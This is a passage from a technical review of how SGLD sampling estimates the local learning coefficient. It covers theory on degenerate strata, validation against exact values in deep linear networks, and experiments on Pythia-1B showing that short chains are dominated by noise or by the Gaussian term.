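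For a²b⁴, the limiting integral on the line a = 0 has the weight 1/b², the same factor that came from integrating out a. The resulting motion is certain to reach the origin, then continues along the line b = 0 and never returns to the line a = 0. At finite temperature, a chain could still return occasionally.

Larsson doesn't prove that the diffusion converges to this motion, or that the motions on separate strata join into a single process. The idea that a chain descends through more and more degenerate strata is therefore still a conjecture for general losses. Larsson recounts that Li and colleagues proved convergence in 2022 for the simpler case where the minima form a smooth surface and the loss has positive curvature in every direction perpendicular to it. They also found a bias towards flatter minima.

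The theorem assumes an analytic loss, which excludes networks with ReLU activations. It also assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction, which is true of the noise that SGLD injects but not of minibatch noise. Finally, the strata are defined by the loss on a fixed dataset, while the LLC is defined by the population loss, and Larsson leaves the relation between the two open.

For LLC estimation, the time scale matters as much as the assumptions. The limiting motion covers a unit distance in a time of order 1, or about 1/ε steps. The published runs compared in the previous section ran for total times εT between about 0.0006 and 1.5, and in the longest of them a strong Gaussian term limited the movement. The theorem suggests where a very long, weakly localized chain would go, but it gives no reason to think that a particular short chain has moved towards a more degenerate solution.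 The time needed can also differ enormously between losses, as the thousand-parameter example shows.

### Chains that fall to lower loss

A chain on a²b⁴ can never reach a loss below its starting value. Chains started from real checkpoints sometimes do, which is a familiar failure. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* shows an example in which the Gaussian term was too weak and the chain escaped to a better solution.

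*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* gives the clearest account. Its model is a small autoencoder that compresses six inputs into two hidden dimensions. At many critical points of the loss, the six weight vectors form a regular polygon, such as a square or a pentagon, with any leftover vectors at zero. Some variants of the square have a much higher loss than the pentagon or hexagon. The negative estimates mentioned earlier arose at the most degenerate of these critical points, when the researchers used the same sampler settings, 500 steps at ε = 0.001, throughout whole training runs.

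At each known critical point, they ran ten chains of 10,000 steps with a step size chosen by hand. They discarded any chain in which more than 5% of its samples had a lower loss than the critical point, and reduced the step size until most chains passed.

The 5% allowance still permits some error. Training runs sometimes moved from the pentagon to a variant whose loss is 0.0069 lower. With 5,000 data points and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 590, so a chain that spent all its time at the lower loss would give an estimate about 4 lower. A chain that dropped to the lower loss only in its last 500 steps would pass, and its estimate would be about 0.2 lower.

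A larger side effect of choosing the step size this way is that the total running time varies by a factor of 100. All the chains have 10,000 steps, but the selected step sizes range from 5 × 10⁻⁷ at the points with the highest loss to 5 × 10⁻⁵ at those with the lowest. By the earlier rule of thumb, which compares nβh with 1/(εT), a direction begins to contribute to the estimate at a curvature of about 0.34 in the shortest runs and 0.0034 in the longest. The estimates rise from 0 to above 9 as the loss falls, and some of that rise could come from the longer running time.

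Step size can't explain all of the variation, because the estimates also differ among points with the same step size. The square variants come in groups of three that differ only in how many biases are positive (zero, one or two). A negative bias is free to vary, but a positive one has to take a particular value, so each positive bias should add at least ½ to the local learning coefficient. Within these groups, each extra positive bias raised the estimate by 0.48 on average.

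### What discarding chains does to the average

When the chains that escaped are discarded, λ̂ is computed from the mean loss conditional on the chain staying. The quasi-stationary distribution also conditions on the chain not having left, but it describes where a surviving chain is at the end of its run, while λ̂ uses every recorded step of each surviving chain, including steps long before the end.

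*On the quasi-ergodic distribution of absorbing Markov processes* (He, Zhang and Zhu, 2016) proves that the time average over surviving paths converges to the quasi-ergodic distribution, which differs from the quasi-stationary distribution. The proof assumes that the survivors approach the quasi-stationary distribution exponentially fast, at a rate that doesn't depend on the starting point. The quasi-ergodic density is the quasi-stationary density multiplied by a factor proportional to the chance of surviving for a long time from each point. A chain that is close to the exit halfway through its run will probably exit before the end, so the surviving paths spend less time near the exit.

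The distinction hardly matters in a deep well, where this factor is nearly constant, but it matters a good deal in a flat interval from −R to R. The quasi-ergodic distribution there has density proportional to cos²(πx/2R) and variance 0.13R², compared with 0.19R² for the quasi-stationary distribution and 0.33R² for the uniform one. If the loss rose slightly along this direction, discarding the chains that left would reduce the direction's contribution by about 60% compared with uniform sampling and about 30% compared with the quasi-stationary distribution.

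The 5% rule matches this theory only roughly. It tests the loss, not the position, so a chain can drop to lower loss, come back and still count as a survivor. A chain that drifts from (0, 1) to the origin on a²b⁴ would always pass, because its loss never drops below the starting value. For the rule to give a quasi-ergodic average, the surviving chains must also run long enough that their starting point no longer matters. Reducing the step size until most chains pass makes escape less likely within the run, but also gives the slow directions less time to relax. If nearly all the chains pass because they have hardly moved, conditioning on survival has little effect, and the result is the average of a short run from w*.

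Lau and colleagues describe the same trade-off in their advice on negative estimates. Smaller steps or shorter chains can prevent a fall in loss but may explore too little, while a stronger Gaussian pull can overwhelm the gradient of the loss. They removed negative and divergent estimates by hand in their image-classifier experiments and report that these were too rare to change the curves. When few chains fail, the conditioning can't shift the average much, as long as failures are equally common across checkpoints.

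## Do the estimates match the true value where it is known?

In deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, SGLD chains with a well-chosen step size often come close to the exact LLC. This is the strongest evidence that the chains respond to the geometry of the loss. But deep linear networks are unusually favourable in several ways, so how far this evidence applies to other networks depends on why the chains succeed here.

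### Why deep linear networks have exact values

A deep linear network with weight matrices W_1, …, W_N multiplies its input by the product W_N⋯W_1. If the data come from a target matrix B, the excess loss is the mean of ‖(W_N⋯W_1 − B)x‖² over the inputs. For a general polynomial loss, finding the LLC requires resolution of singularities, which is impractical for all but very small models. For deep linear networks, the symmetries between layers make the calculation possible.

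In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the smallest LLC among all the optimal parameters. If every layer has width d and B has rank r, it simplifies to

λ_min = ½ r(2d − r) + [(N + 1)Δ² + q(N − q)] / (4N),

where Δ = d − r and q is the remainder when we divide Δ by N. A ten-layer network of width 1,000 has ten million parameters, so a non-degenerate minimum would have an LLC of five million. For a target of rank 250, the formula gives 373,437.5.

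Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, worked out the shape of the whole set of optimal parameters, which consists of several pieces that can cross. A piece's codimension is the number of independent constraints that define it. The LLC at a point is half the smallest codimension among the pieces that pass through it. The ranks of the matrices and of every product of consecutive matrices determine which pieces those are. If all layers have width d, no piece needs more than d² constraints, one for each entry of B. The LLC is therefore at most d²/2, and by Aoyagi's formula it is more than d²/4.

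### Networks with up to 100 million parameters

Lau and colleagues and the forerunner of their final paper, *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, report the same large test. They generated random networks in six size classes and chose one step size for each class:

| Parameters | Layers | Widths | Step size | Steps | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 99 |
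| about 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100 |
| about 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 100 |
| about 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 99 |
| about 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 93 |
| about 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 54 |

The datasets had 100,000 examples for the two smallest classes and a million for the others. All chains used γ = 1, β = 1/log n and minibatches of 500, and the estimates used only the last tenth of each chain. The largest classes have fewer runs, partly because they needed more computation and partly because some chains diverged.

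The estimates followed the theoretical values closely at every size, whether the chain started at the parameters that generated the data or at parameters found by 50,000 steps of ordinary training.

Both papers acknowledge a flaw in the comparison. The chains started at random optimal parameters, but the theoretical value was Aoyagi's minimum, which is only a lower bound on the LLC at those points. The two are equal if every matrix has full rank, but Lau and colleagues gave each matrix a random rank with probability one half. For three d × d matrices, one of rank d/2 and the others invertible, the true LLC is d²/2, which is 9% higher than the minimum of about 0.458d². With a target of zero and many layers, the true LLC can be almost twice the minimum. At such points, an estimate that matched the minimum would be too low.

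In the forerunner, the researchers also tracked λ̂ during training, in networks with five inputs and five outputs that learn one singular direction of the target at a time. At each checkpoint, they replaced the labels with the network's own outputs, which removes any remaining slope by making the checkpoint an exact minimum. λ̂ rose with each drop in the training loss, and they concluded that the estimate detects the change in rank.

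However, the exact LLC doesn't change in this experiment. The weights start at random values, so every matrix has full rank, and small changes to the weights can move the 25 entries of the product in any direction. If the hidden layers have at least five units, the LLC is 25/2 = 12.5 at every checkpoint. Even if we treat the network as having rank r, Aoyagi's formula gives 12.5 for every r when the hidden layers have at least ten units.

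So the stepwise changes in λ̂ must come from the scale at which the chain sampled. These chains ran for 100 steps with ε = 10⁻⁶ and nβ of about 1,090, so a direction needed a curvature of around 9 to relax during the run. As the network learns a singular direction, the loss becomes steeper in the weights that carry it, and those weights begin to contribute to the estimate. The estimate therefore follows the network's effective rank, which is useful to know, but it does not measure the volume exponent.

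### Exact values at special and generic points

Hitchcock and Hoogland removed the flaw in the comparison by generating two kinds of optimal parameters whose exact LLC they could calculate. Special points are the most degenerate optimal parameters. At these points, every matrix and every product of consecutive matrices has the same rank as the target, and Aoyagi's formula gives the LLC. For generic points, they drew the rank of each matrix at random and calculated the LLC using the theory of Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi. This requires solving a series of integer optimization problems that becomes too long for larger networks, so the generic networks have at most about 10,000 parameters.

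In both cases they began with matrices of zeros and ones, then applied random changes of basis between the layers, which make the weights look less artificial without changing the LLC. The special networks came in four classes and had from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters, up to 40 layers and widths of up to 3,000. For each class, they generated 100 problems and ran one chain of 50,000 steps on each. As before, they set γ = 1, used a million examples and kept only the last tenth of each chain.

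They compared five samplers. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD divides each parameter's step size by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, and an Adam-like version also averages the gradients themselves. SGHMC adds momentum and friction, and SGNHT adjusts the friction as it runs.

| Sampler | As the step size varies | At special and generic points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGLD | mean error near zero only where many runs diverge | too low at special points, accurate at generic ones |
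| RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD | accurate over a wide range, then fails abruptly | slightly too high at special points, clearly too high at generic ones |
| Adam-like SGLD | accurate over a wide range, then worsens gradually | slightly too high at special points, clearly too high at generic ones |
| SGHMC and SGNHT | accurate over a narrower range | the best of the five in these small networks |

Every sampler had some step size at which the mean relative error, (λ − λ̂)/λ, was about zero. This mean is over different networks, so errors in individual networks can be much larger. RMSProp and Adam had the best combination of small mean error and small scatter at special points in the larger networks. Their advantage was clearest at ten million parameters, narrower at 100 million and less clear at 100,000.

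Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp to Adam because its failures are easier to notice. When the step size is too large, RMSProp's estimates jump to orders of magnitude above half the number of parameters, which is the largest value an LLC can have, and the loss trace shows large spikes. Someone who doesn't know the true value can therefore see that something is wrong. When Adam fails, its loss traces show no obvious sign of it.

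They also tried plain SGLD and RMSProp on one attention head in a small four-layer transformer, with step sizes from 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻³. Only RMSProp's estimates followed similar curves over training across these step sizes. The true value isn't known for this attention head, so the test only shows that the RMSProp estimates depend less on the step size.

Many applications only need the estimates to be in the right order. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore took all pairs of networks in a class and counted how often the estimates had the same order as the true LLCs. RMSProp and Adam again did well over a wider range of step sizes, and they ordered the networks well even at step sizes too small to give accurate estimates.

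This is weaker evidence than it looks because the networks differ so much in width. In the ten-million class, the width d ranges from 500 to 2,000, so d² varies by a factor of 16, while the LLC always lies between d²/4 and d²/2. By a rough calculation, ranking these networks by width alone would order more than 90% of pairs correctly. Researchers who follow a network through training compare checkpoints with identical widths, so a fairer test for that use would keep the architecture fixed and vary only the rank.

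### Why special points are harder for plain SGLD

At a special point, we can choose coordinates in which the i-th of the N matrices contains a Δ × Δ block A_i that is zero at that point. Near the point, the loss behaves like a sum of r(2d − r) squares plus ‖A_N⋯A_1‖². The squares account for the first term of Aoyagi's formula and the blocks for the second. If all the blocks grow together, ‖A_N⋯A_1‖² rises as the 2N-th power of their weights, so it contributes late in the chain.

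Less of the LLC comes from such blocks at generic points than at special points, even when the total is the same. For example, with two layers of width 40 and a target of rank 10, the LLC is 687.5 both at a special point where both matrices have rank 10 and at a point where both have rank 20. Quadratic directions contribute 350 of this at the first point and 600 at the second. A chain that captured only those directions would therefore be 49% too low at the first point and 13% too low at the second. Plain SGLD's errors have the same pattern.

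Hitchcock and Hoogland found that at special points a larger step size hardly improved the estimates and caused more numerical failures. A rough calculation suggests this is because the step size was already about large enough. If the entries of each block spread freely until they have variance v, the blocks add about Δ(Δv)^N to the loss. In the earlier ten-layer example, where Δ is 750, this reaches the blocks' full share of the estimate when v is about 0.0007. The entries reach that variance in 50,000 steps at ε = 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, close to the 2 × 10⁻⁸ that Lau and colleagues chose for networks of this size.

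Each entry has then moved by only about 0.03, but small random changes add up in a wide matrix. The largest singular value of each block is already about 1.5, comparable to those of the original weights. If the blocks grow much further, their effects multiply from layer to layer and the loss becomes steeper, so a step size that was stable at the start may become unstable. This would explain why plain SGLD becomes accurate at nearly the same step sizes at which it starts to diverge.

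The overestimates from RMSProp and Adam at generic points remain unexplained. One possible cause is that both samplers change their step sizes as they run. Exact sampling with changing step sizes generally requires a correction to the drift, which the versions tested here omit.

### Did the known answers guide the tuning?

To compare special and generic points, Hitchcock and Hoogland used the step size that gave the most accurate estimates on average, so the exact values directly determined the setting. Lau and colleagues relied on loss traces and the acceptance rate of a Metropolis test, which they recommend keeping between 90% and 95%. But they developed these rules on deep linear networks, and according to the earlier paper, theoretical values gave "strong feedback" on the procedure. The known values therefore influenced their tuning too, though less directly.

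A single step size gave accurate estimates for dozens of networks with different depths, widths and ranks. One adjustable number can't fit dozens of separate values, so this rules out the possibility that the researchers adjusted each chain until it gave the right answer. It is less convincing evidence against the possibility that opposite errors cancel. The networks were all generated the same way, so they have similar mixes of curvatures, and errors that cancel in one of them might cancel in most.

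We can check this for the networks that Hitchcock and Hoogland built. If the inputs have unit variance, every non-zero curvature before the changes of basis is a multiple of 2, up to 2N. The changes of basis have singular values between e^(−1/2) and e^(1/2), which keeps all the non-zero curvatures between about 0.04 and 109N. At nβ = 72,000 and ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸, a direction with curvature 2 relaxes in about 1,000 of the 50,000 steps. In a direction with curvature 20, each step removes a fraction a = 0.014 of the displacement.

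Minibatches add some error even when the labels contain no noise, because each batch of m inputs gives a slightly different curvature. For random inputs, this multiplies the step-size inflation by about 1 + d/m. With a width of 1,000 and batches of 500, the inflation at curvature 20 is only about 2%. Both errors are therefore small in the quadratic directions, and the chains can give the right answer without the errors cancelling. Cancellation remains possible at special points, because plain SGLD reaches zero mean error close to its stability limit, where inflation is largest.

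### Exact values in other models

*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* supplies a test in which nobody tuned the sampler to the answer. Its networks apply the same 2 × 2 weight matrix in every layer, with a power of the input as the activation function. The entries of the matrix are θ₁ + θ₂, θ₁² and θ₂², so the whole network has two parameters. The paper computed the LLC at θ = 0 exactly and compared it with SGLD at one fixed setting: five chains of 10,000 steps with ε = 10⁻⁵ and γ = 1. With squaring as the activation, the results were:

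| Layers | Exact LLC | SGLD estimate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 3/28 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 1/20 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 3/124 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

With cubes and fourth powers, the estimates were also too low in every case that gave a number, and the three largest networks returned numerical errors.

The chains' running time probably explains much of this. With one layer, the loss is quadratic in one direction and quartic in another, which gives a learning coefficient of ½ + ¼ = ¾. The exact values for deeper networks match those for this loss raised to the power 2^L − 1, where L is the number of layers. With five layers, the loss would rise as the 62nd power in one direction and the 124th in the other. Such a loss is practically zero until the parameters have moved a distance of about 1, but a free walk as long as these chains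 spreads by only √(εT) ≈ 0.32. Beyond a distance of about 1, the loss rises so steeply that a chain can easily overflow. These are extreme examples, and the paper warns that SGLD estimates are sensitive to the settings, but they show that an untuned chain can give a stable-looking estimate that is off by 75%.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* derives exact LLCs for networks with quadratic activations that learn arithmetic modulo p. The derived LLCs grow linearly with p and with the width of the network, and so did the estimates. This tests the estimator on a nonlinear network, but only up to a constant factor, because the estimates would still grow linearly if the chains captured the same fraction of the LLC in every network.

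Lau and colleagues also compared SGLD with a full-gradient sampler that corrects for its finite step size with a Metropolis test. On a small ReLU network with two hidden layers, the two samplers gave similar estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This is good evidence that minibatches and finite steps caused little error in this network. But both samplers started at the same point and used the same step size, so if they also ran for the same number of steps, stopping too early would cause about the same error in both.

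A last check uses a known property of the LLC instead of a known value. Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by a constant and dividing the next layer by the same constant leaves the LLC unchanged. Lau and colleagues varied this constant over eight orders of magnitude, and λ̂ stayed the same. They had to set the two layers' step sizes by hand to match the rescaling, so the result doesn't show that ordinary SGLD has this invariance.

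### What deep linear networks leave untested

The spectrum of a deep linear network has a wide gap. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's networks, curvatures are either exactly zero or at least about 0.04, while the localization cutoff γ/nβ is about 0.000014. The Gaussian term therefore hardly affects the count of quadratic directions. Pythia-1B has no such gap, so we can't infer from success on deep linear networks how the estimator treats the many directions near the cutoff in a language model.

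The large tests also used different settings, with at least 10,000 steps and an nβ of at least 8,700. The earlier work on attention heads used nβ = 30 and γ = 200. At those values, a direction with curvature 2 would contribute 0.12 to the estimate at equilibrium instead of 0.5. The accuracy of long, weakly localized chains is therefore not evidence that short, strongly localized chains are accurate.

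Lau and colleagues also generated their labels without noise, so every example has zero loss and zero gradient at the starting point. Minibatch noise therefore vanishes there and stays small nearby. In a language model, minibatch noise doesn't vanish, and at an nβ as large as theirs it could inflate the estimates considerably.

Finally, deep linear networks have only mild singularities. Their LLC is always half the local codimension, whereas in general this is only an upper bound, as Hitchcock and Hoogland point out. For w⁴, half the codimension is ½ but the LLC is ¼. In the tanh network that learns zero, half the codimension is 64 but the LLC is only about 5.65. A method that only counted the constraints at a typical nearby solution would therefore pass every test on deep linear networks, but its estimate for the tanh network would be about 11 times too high.

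According to an earlier paper from 2024, a test on deep nonlinear networks would have to wait for new mathematics. Watanabe's formula already makes a test possible on the shallow tanh network. But at nβ = 72,000, even a perfect sampler would give an estimate well below that network's true LLC, so a low estimate wouldn't show that the chain had failed.

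## What do the chains do in a large language model?

Nobody knows the true LLC of a large language model, so researchers can't check an estimate against it. They can still measure how far a chain moves and how much of that movement the loss controls. Ji and colleagues did this in Pythia-1B, in the most direct test so far of whether short chains mostly measure their own noise.

### Bracket matching in Pythia-1B

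Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP block, which makes 144 components. Its developers released 154 checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000. Ji and colleagues gave each checkpoint strings of nested brackets, with two or four bracket types, and scored the model only where the next token is a closing bracket. The correct token closes the most recent unmatched opening bracket. This task has a known algorithm, so they could identify the components that carry it out by removing parts of the network, without using any geometry.

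With four bracket types, the final checkpoint gives the right closing bracket the highest probability at 59.5% of the scored positions. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranks the right one first 86% of the time. Most of its errors (77%) are opening brackets, which would also be legal at 89% of the scored positions. These still count as errors in the loss, so the trained weights are not at a minimum of the loss the chains use.

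To judge how far a chain has strayed, Ji and colleagues defined a region around each checkpoint in which the predictions hardly change. Inside this region, the average KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) from the trained model's predictions is at most 0.02 nats. The loss changes by at most 0.1 nats and the accuracy by at most two percentage points. No weight matrix or bias vector moves by more than half the typical size of its entries.

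The main sweep used plain SGLD on every component, every layer and the whole model at every checkpoint. Across both versions of the task, it produced 49,588 estimates, each from two chains. Chains on single components ran for 160 steps and chains on the whole model for 210, all with nβ = 1.77 and a very weak Gaussian term (γ between 0.012 and 0.1).

### The same noise without the loss

Ji and colleagues ran a control experiment in 24 conditions: four heads, one MLP block and the whole model, each at four checkpoints. They ran every chain twice with identical random noise, once as usual and once without the loss gradient.

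In the usual chains, the median ratio of the gradient term to the noise at each step was 9.8 × 10⁻⁶. The median chain ended 4.76 times the typical weight away from its starting point. When noise that large is added to a weight matrix, the trained weights make up only about 4% of the resulting matrix's squared norm.

For the whole model at the final checkpoint, the loss on closing brackets was 1.38 nats before sampling. During the chain, it averaged 10.56 with the gradient and 11.59 without it. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,304 tokens would give 10.83, so the sampled networks performed at about chance level. The gradient reduced the rise in loss by only a tenth. The main sweep divides the loss by all positions, not just the scored ones. In those units, the estimate would be about 5.5 with the gradient and 6.1 without it.

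The loss can still influence a chain when the gradient steps are tiny compared with the noise. The noise spreads over every parameter, while the gradient points in a single direction at each step. With a billion parameters, the noise along any one direction is about 32,000 times smaller than its total length, so an overall gradient-to-noise ratio of 10⁻⁵ would be about 0.3 along the gradient. Gradient steps can also add up over time, while random steps partly cancel. The gradient can therefore lower the loss by a whole nat while hardly affecting the distance travelled.

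But the ratio is too small for a chain that has settled in many directions. A head has about 2.1 million parameters. If its chain had settled in just one direction, with each step removing 1% of the displacement, the ratio would be about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The measured median is a fifth of that, and 16 of the 24 conditions were heads, so most of these chains had probably not settled in even one direction.

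### The settings of the reference library

An nβ of 1.77 is unusually low, so the main sweep might have used poor settings. Ji and colleagues repeated the 24 conditions with the settings of DevInterp, the reference software library for LLC estimation: γ = 100 and nβ = 636, which is n/log n for the 5,475 scored positions. They also tried nβ = 1,700, and used two step sizes at each temperature. The table gives medians over the 24 conditions, except in the last column, which gives the whole model's loss at the final checkpoint (1.38 before sampling).

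| Setting | Displacement, in typical weights | Chains ending in the region | KL from the trained model | Whole-model loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main sweep, nβ = 1.77 | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 3.28 | 10.56 |
| γ = 100, nβ = 636, ε = 10⁻⁵ | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 1.56 | 0.81 |
| γ = 100, nβ = 1,700, ε = 10⁻⁵ | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| γ = 100, nβ = 636, ε = 10⁻⁴ | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.20 | 3.42 |
| γ = 100, nβ = 1,700, ε = 10⁻⁴ | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.53 | 7.24 |
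| γ = 10⁶, ε = 10⁻⁷ | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 0.00016 | 1.41 |

No chain with the library's settings ended in the region. The displacement was the same at both temperatures, so the loss had almost no influence on it. The formula for a chain driven only by the noise and the Gaussian term predicts 2.33 times as much displacement at the larger step size as at the smaller one, close to the measured ratio of 2.32.

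The loss did influence the estimate, but in an unwelcome way. With the smaller step size, the chain fine-tuned the model on the 128 test strings, and the whole model's loss fell below its starting value. The chain went through the strings ten times, in 160 steps with batches of eight. Across the settings, λ̂ was negative in 21 to 24 of the 24 conditions. At the smaller step size, the median was −172 for nβ = 636 and −544 for nβ = 1,700, which correspond to average losses about 0.27 and 0.32 nats below the start. The loss fell because the chain started on a slope, where the model could lower its loss just by shifting probability from opening brackets to closing ones.

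At equilibrium, a larger nβ should lower the average loss. In these runs it raised the whole model's loss at both step sizes, so the steps were probably too large for the steepest directions. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the chains on the whole model and on the MLP blocks diverged.

### Why stronger localization leaves only the Gaussian

The last row of the table shows that a strong enough Gaussian term can keep a chain in the region. To hold the displacement to 0.05 of the typical weight, γ has to be about 700,000, which is tens of millions of times its value in the main sweep. This is why Ji and colleagues conclude that only the Gaussian is left.

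Their curvature measurements confirm this. With displacements measured in units of the typical weight, a spread of 0.05 corresponds to a localization strength of 1/0.05² = 400. At nβ = 636, a direction then needs a curvature of about 0.6 to contribute half its full amount. In the heads they examined most closely, the curvatures of all 2.1 million directions add up to between 0.07 and 0.16 at the final checkpoint, so no single direction can reach this cutoff, even at nβ = 1,700, where it is about 0.24.

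This conclusion depends on nβ. At nβ = 10⁶ the cutoff would fall to 0.0004, and the localized posterior could respond to the loss while staying in the region. But SGLD would need very small steps to sample it. A batch of eight strings has about 340 scored positions, and the earlier rough formula for minibatch noise gives the step size needed to keep the resulting error below 10%. With steps that small, even the steepest direction would need about 20,000 steps to settle, and the others more. So this model does have a localized posterior that could be used to answer the original question, but chains of a few hundred minibatch steps can't sample it.

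### What the estimates follow over training

If a chain always wrecks the network, the average sampled loss will be about the same at every checkpoint. Calling this constant C, the estimate becomes

λ̂ ≈ nβ (C − L_n(w*)).

If the sampled loss stays constant, the estimate will rise during training because the trained model's loss falls. This is close to what happened for the whole model. Across the 154 checkpoints, the correlation between the estimate and the negative of the model's own loss was 0.989 with two bracket types and 0.991 with four. A constant sampled loss accounted for 86% and 92% of the variation in the estimates, respectively. The best-fitting constants were 9.0 and 9.8 nats on closing brackets, which is somewhat better than chance.

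Most of this agreement comes from early training, when the loss falls fastest. From step 2,000 onward, the constant-loss formula accounted for only 18% and 49% of the variation, so something else must also be changing the estimate. It could be how well the network withstands large random changes to its weights.

For single components, the trained model's loss explains less. Ji and colleagues compared each component's estimates with the development of one internal variable, the distance to the most recent unmatched opening bracket, which they tracked by fitting a linear readout to the activations in an early layer. The median correlation was 0.75, or 0.60 after removing a linear trend over the checkpoints. Two curvature measures also correlated with this variable at nearly 0.4, but their correlations fell to about zero after the trend was removed.

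Part of the remaining association comes from the size of the weights. The noise has the same absolute size at every checkpoint, so it damages components with small weights more. After controlling for weight size as well as loss and training step, the median association was 0.46. The same analysis on changes between neighbouring checkpoints gave only 0.02. The estimates therefore share a slow trend with this variable, but they don't show when it changes.

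With the same controls, these estimates were essentially unrelated to the trace of each component's curvature matrix (partial correlation −0.07). They were more closely related to the fourth-order coefficient of the loss (0.50), which describes how the loss departs from a parabola, and to a soft count of constrained directions (0.37), which is much closer to what an LLC estimate should measure. So the chains carry some information about the network, even though they leave the region where its predictions remain intact.

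The ranking of components was also stable across data. The median rank correlation between the artificial strings and brackets in natural text was 0.89 for the SGLD estimates and 0.35 for the effects of removing a component. Ji and colleagues take this as evidence of a stable measurement, but it could equally reflect the noise, because the size of a component's weights doesn't depend on the input.

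Averaging over only the last 60 steps raises the estimates but barely changes the ranking of components or the correlation with the internal variable, which went from 0.71 to 0.73 on the checkpoints with stored traces. The loss was usually still rising during those 60 steps. The median rise from the first half to the second was 0.128 nats, which adds about 0.23 to the estimate. Ji and colleagues therefore describe the main sweep as a response to a finite run, not an average over the posterior.

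### Sampling with a Metropolis test

For comparison, Ji and colleagues sampled a localized posterior with a method that has no step-size error. Each proposal shrinks the current displacement from the checkpoint and adds Gaussian noise, and a Metropolis test based on the loss over the whole dataset then accepts or rejects it. They replaced the usual loss with the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, which makes the checkpoint an exact minimum and rules out negative estimates.

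The chains at the final checkpoint ran with nβ = 1,000 and a Gaussian whose spread was 0.1 times the size of a typical weight. They sampled all 144 components on artificial strings and on natural text, and all 288 cases passed the standard convergence checks. These checks compare four chains with one another and require the equivalent of at least 400 independent samples.

The estimates almost exactly matched the predictions from the trace of the curvature matrix, with rank correlations of 0.997 on the artificial strings and 0.999 on natural text. For the eight heads of the first layer, the trace formula predicts a combined estimate of about 4.12, and the separate Metropolis estimates add up to 4.14. Sampling all eight heads together gave 3.90, because some of the heads' parameters constrain the same outputs.

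The chains converged easily here because the Gaussian almost entirely determines the distribution they sample. Each proposal keeps only 44% of the old displacement, so it is close to a fresh draw from the Gaussian. The acceptance test can accept such proposals often only if random draws already have a suitable loss. The temperature dependence also suggests that the Gaussian dominates. Doubling nβ multiplied the estimate by a median of 1.95 on a panel of 18 components, whereas an estimate that had reached the LLC would not change.

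To test lower temperatures, Ji and colleagues ran a second Metropolis sampler, which uses gradients, on seven components at six checkpoints. They varied nβ from 100 to 10⁶ and the Gaussian's spread from 0.05 to 0.4 typical weights. For each of the 630 combinations, they sampled both the actual loss and its quadratic approximation. Both versions passed the convergence check for the loss in 405 combinations. Most failures occurred at nβ of 10⁵ or more, where the steepest directions force small steps and the other directions settle slowly. Chains on MLP blocks with the widest Gaussian also failed often, and many of them left the region.

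At the narrowest spread, the actual and quadratic estimates agreed to within 1.2% at every temperature. At a spread of 0.15, the actual estimate was 1–10% higher. The convergence checks therefore validate the sampler mainly where the estimate could be calculated from the curvature alone. At large nβ, where the samples would start to count constrained directions, the evidence comes from the curvature spectrum and from draws based on the quadratic approximation.

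The Gaussian-dominated estimates are still informative about the network. They were used to rank the 144 components, and this ranking was compared with a ranking by the effect of removing each component. The rank correlation was 0.64 on the artificial strings but only 0.16 on natural text. With noise of the same absolute size in every weight, the correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56, so the agreement depends heavily on how the noise is scaled across weights.

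The comparison between the SGLD and Metropolis runs shows that reliable sampling is possible in Pythia-1B at a much smaller scale than the SGLD chains explored. It doesn't isolate the effect of the Metropolis test, because the loss, the temperature and the localization also differ.

### How far do these results carry?

The main sweep's temperature was so high that a longer chain wouldn't have helped. In the sweep's units, a network that guesses uniformly has a loss about 3.2 nats higher than the trained model's. At nβ = 1.77, the posterior density at the trained weights is only about 280 times that at such a network. In a space of a billion dimensions, useless networks outnumber good ones by much more than that, so even a perfect sampler with these settings would probably return chance-level networks too.

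The runs with the library's settings are a fairer test, but they had only 160 steps, compared with up to 50,000 in the deep linear networks. Ji and colleagues also used SGLD without preconditioning. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that adaptive samplers give better estimates in deep linear networks. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, a 2025 paper that uses the same kind of sampling to trace predictions back to training data, also reports better results from adaptive samplers over a wider range of settings. Nobody has run the no-gradient control on an adaptive sampler in a large model.

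The choice of task matters most for the negative estimates. Pythia-1B was never trained to complete brackets, and on ordinary text its weights should be much closer to a minimum. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) sampled small transformers that solve a bracket task perfectly, using 5,000 draws at nβ = 100. They used the results to choose training data that would raise the LLC of one of two competing algorithms, and retraining changed the share of networks that learned each one. This suggests that comparisons between estimates can be useful when the network is small and sits near a minimum.

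Ji and colleagues studied only one language model, but their explanation for the large displacements applies more generally, because the distance a chain travels depends mainly on the step size, the number of steps and the Gaussian term.

### Chains in other large models

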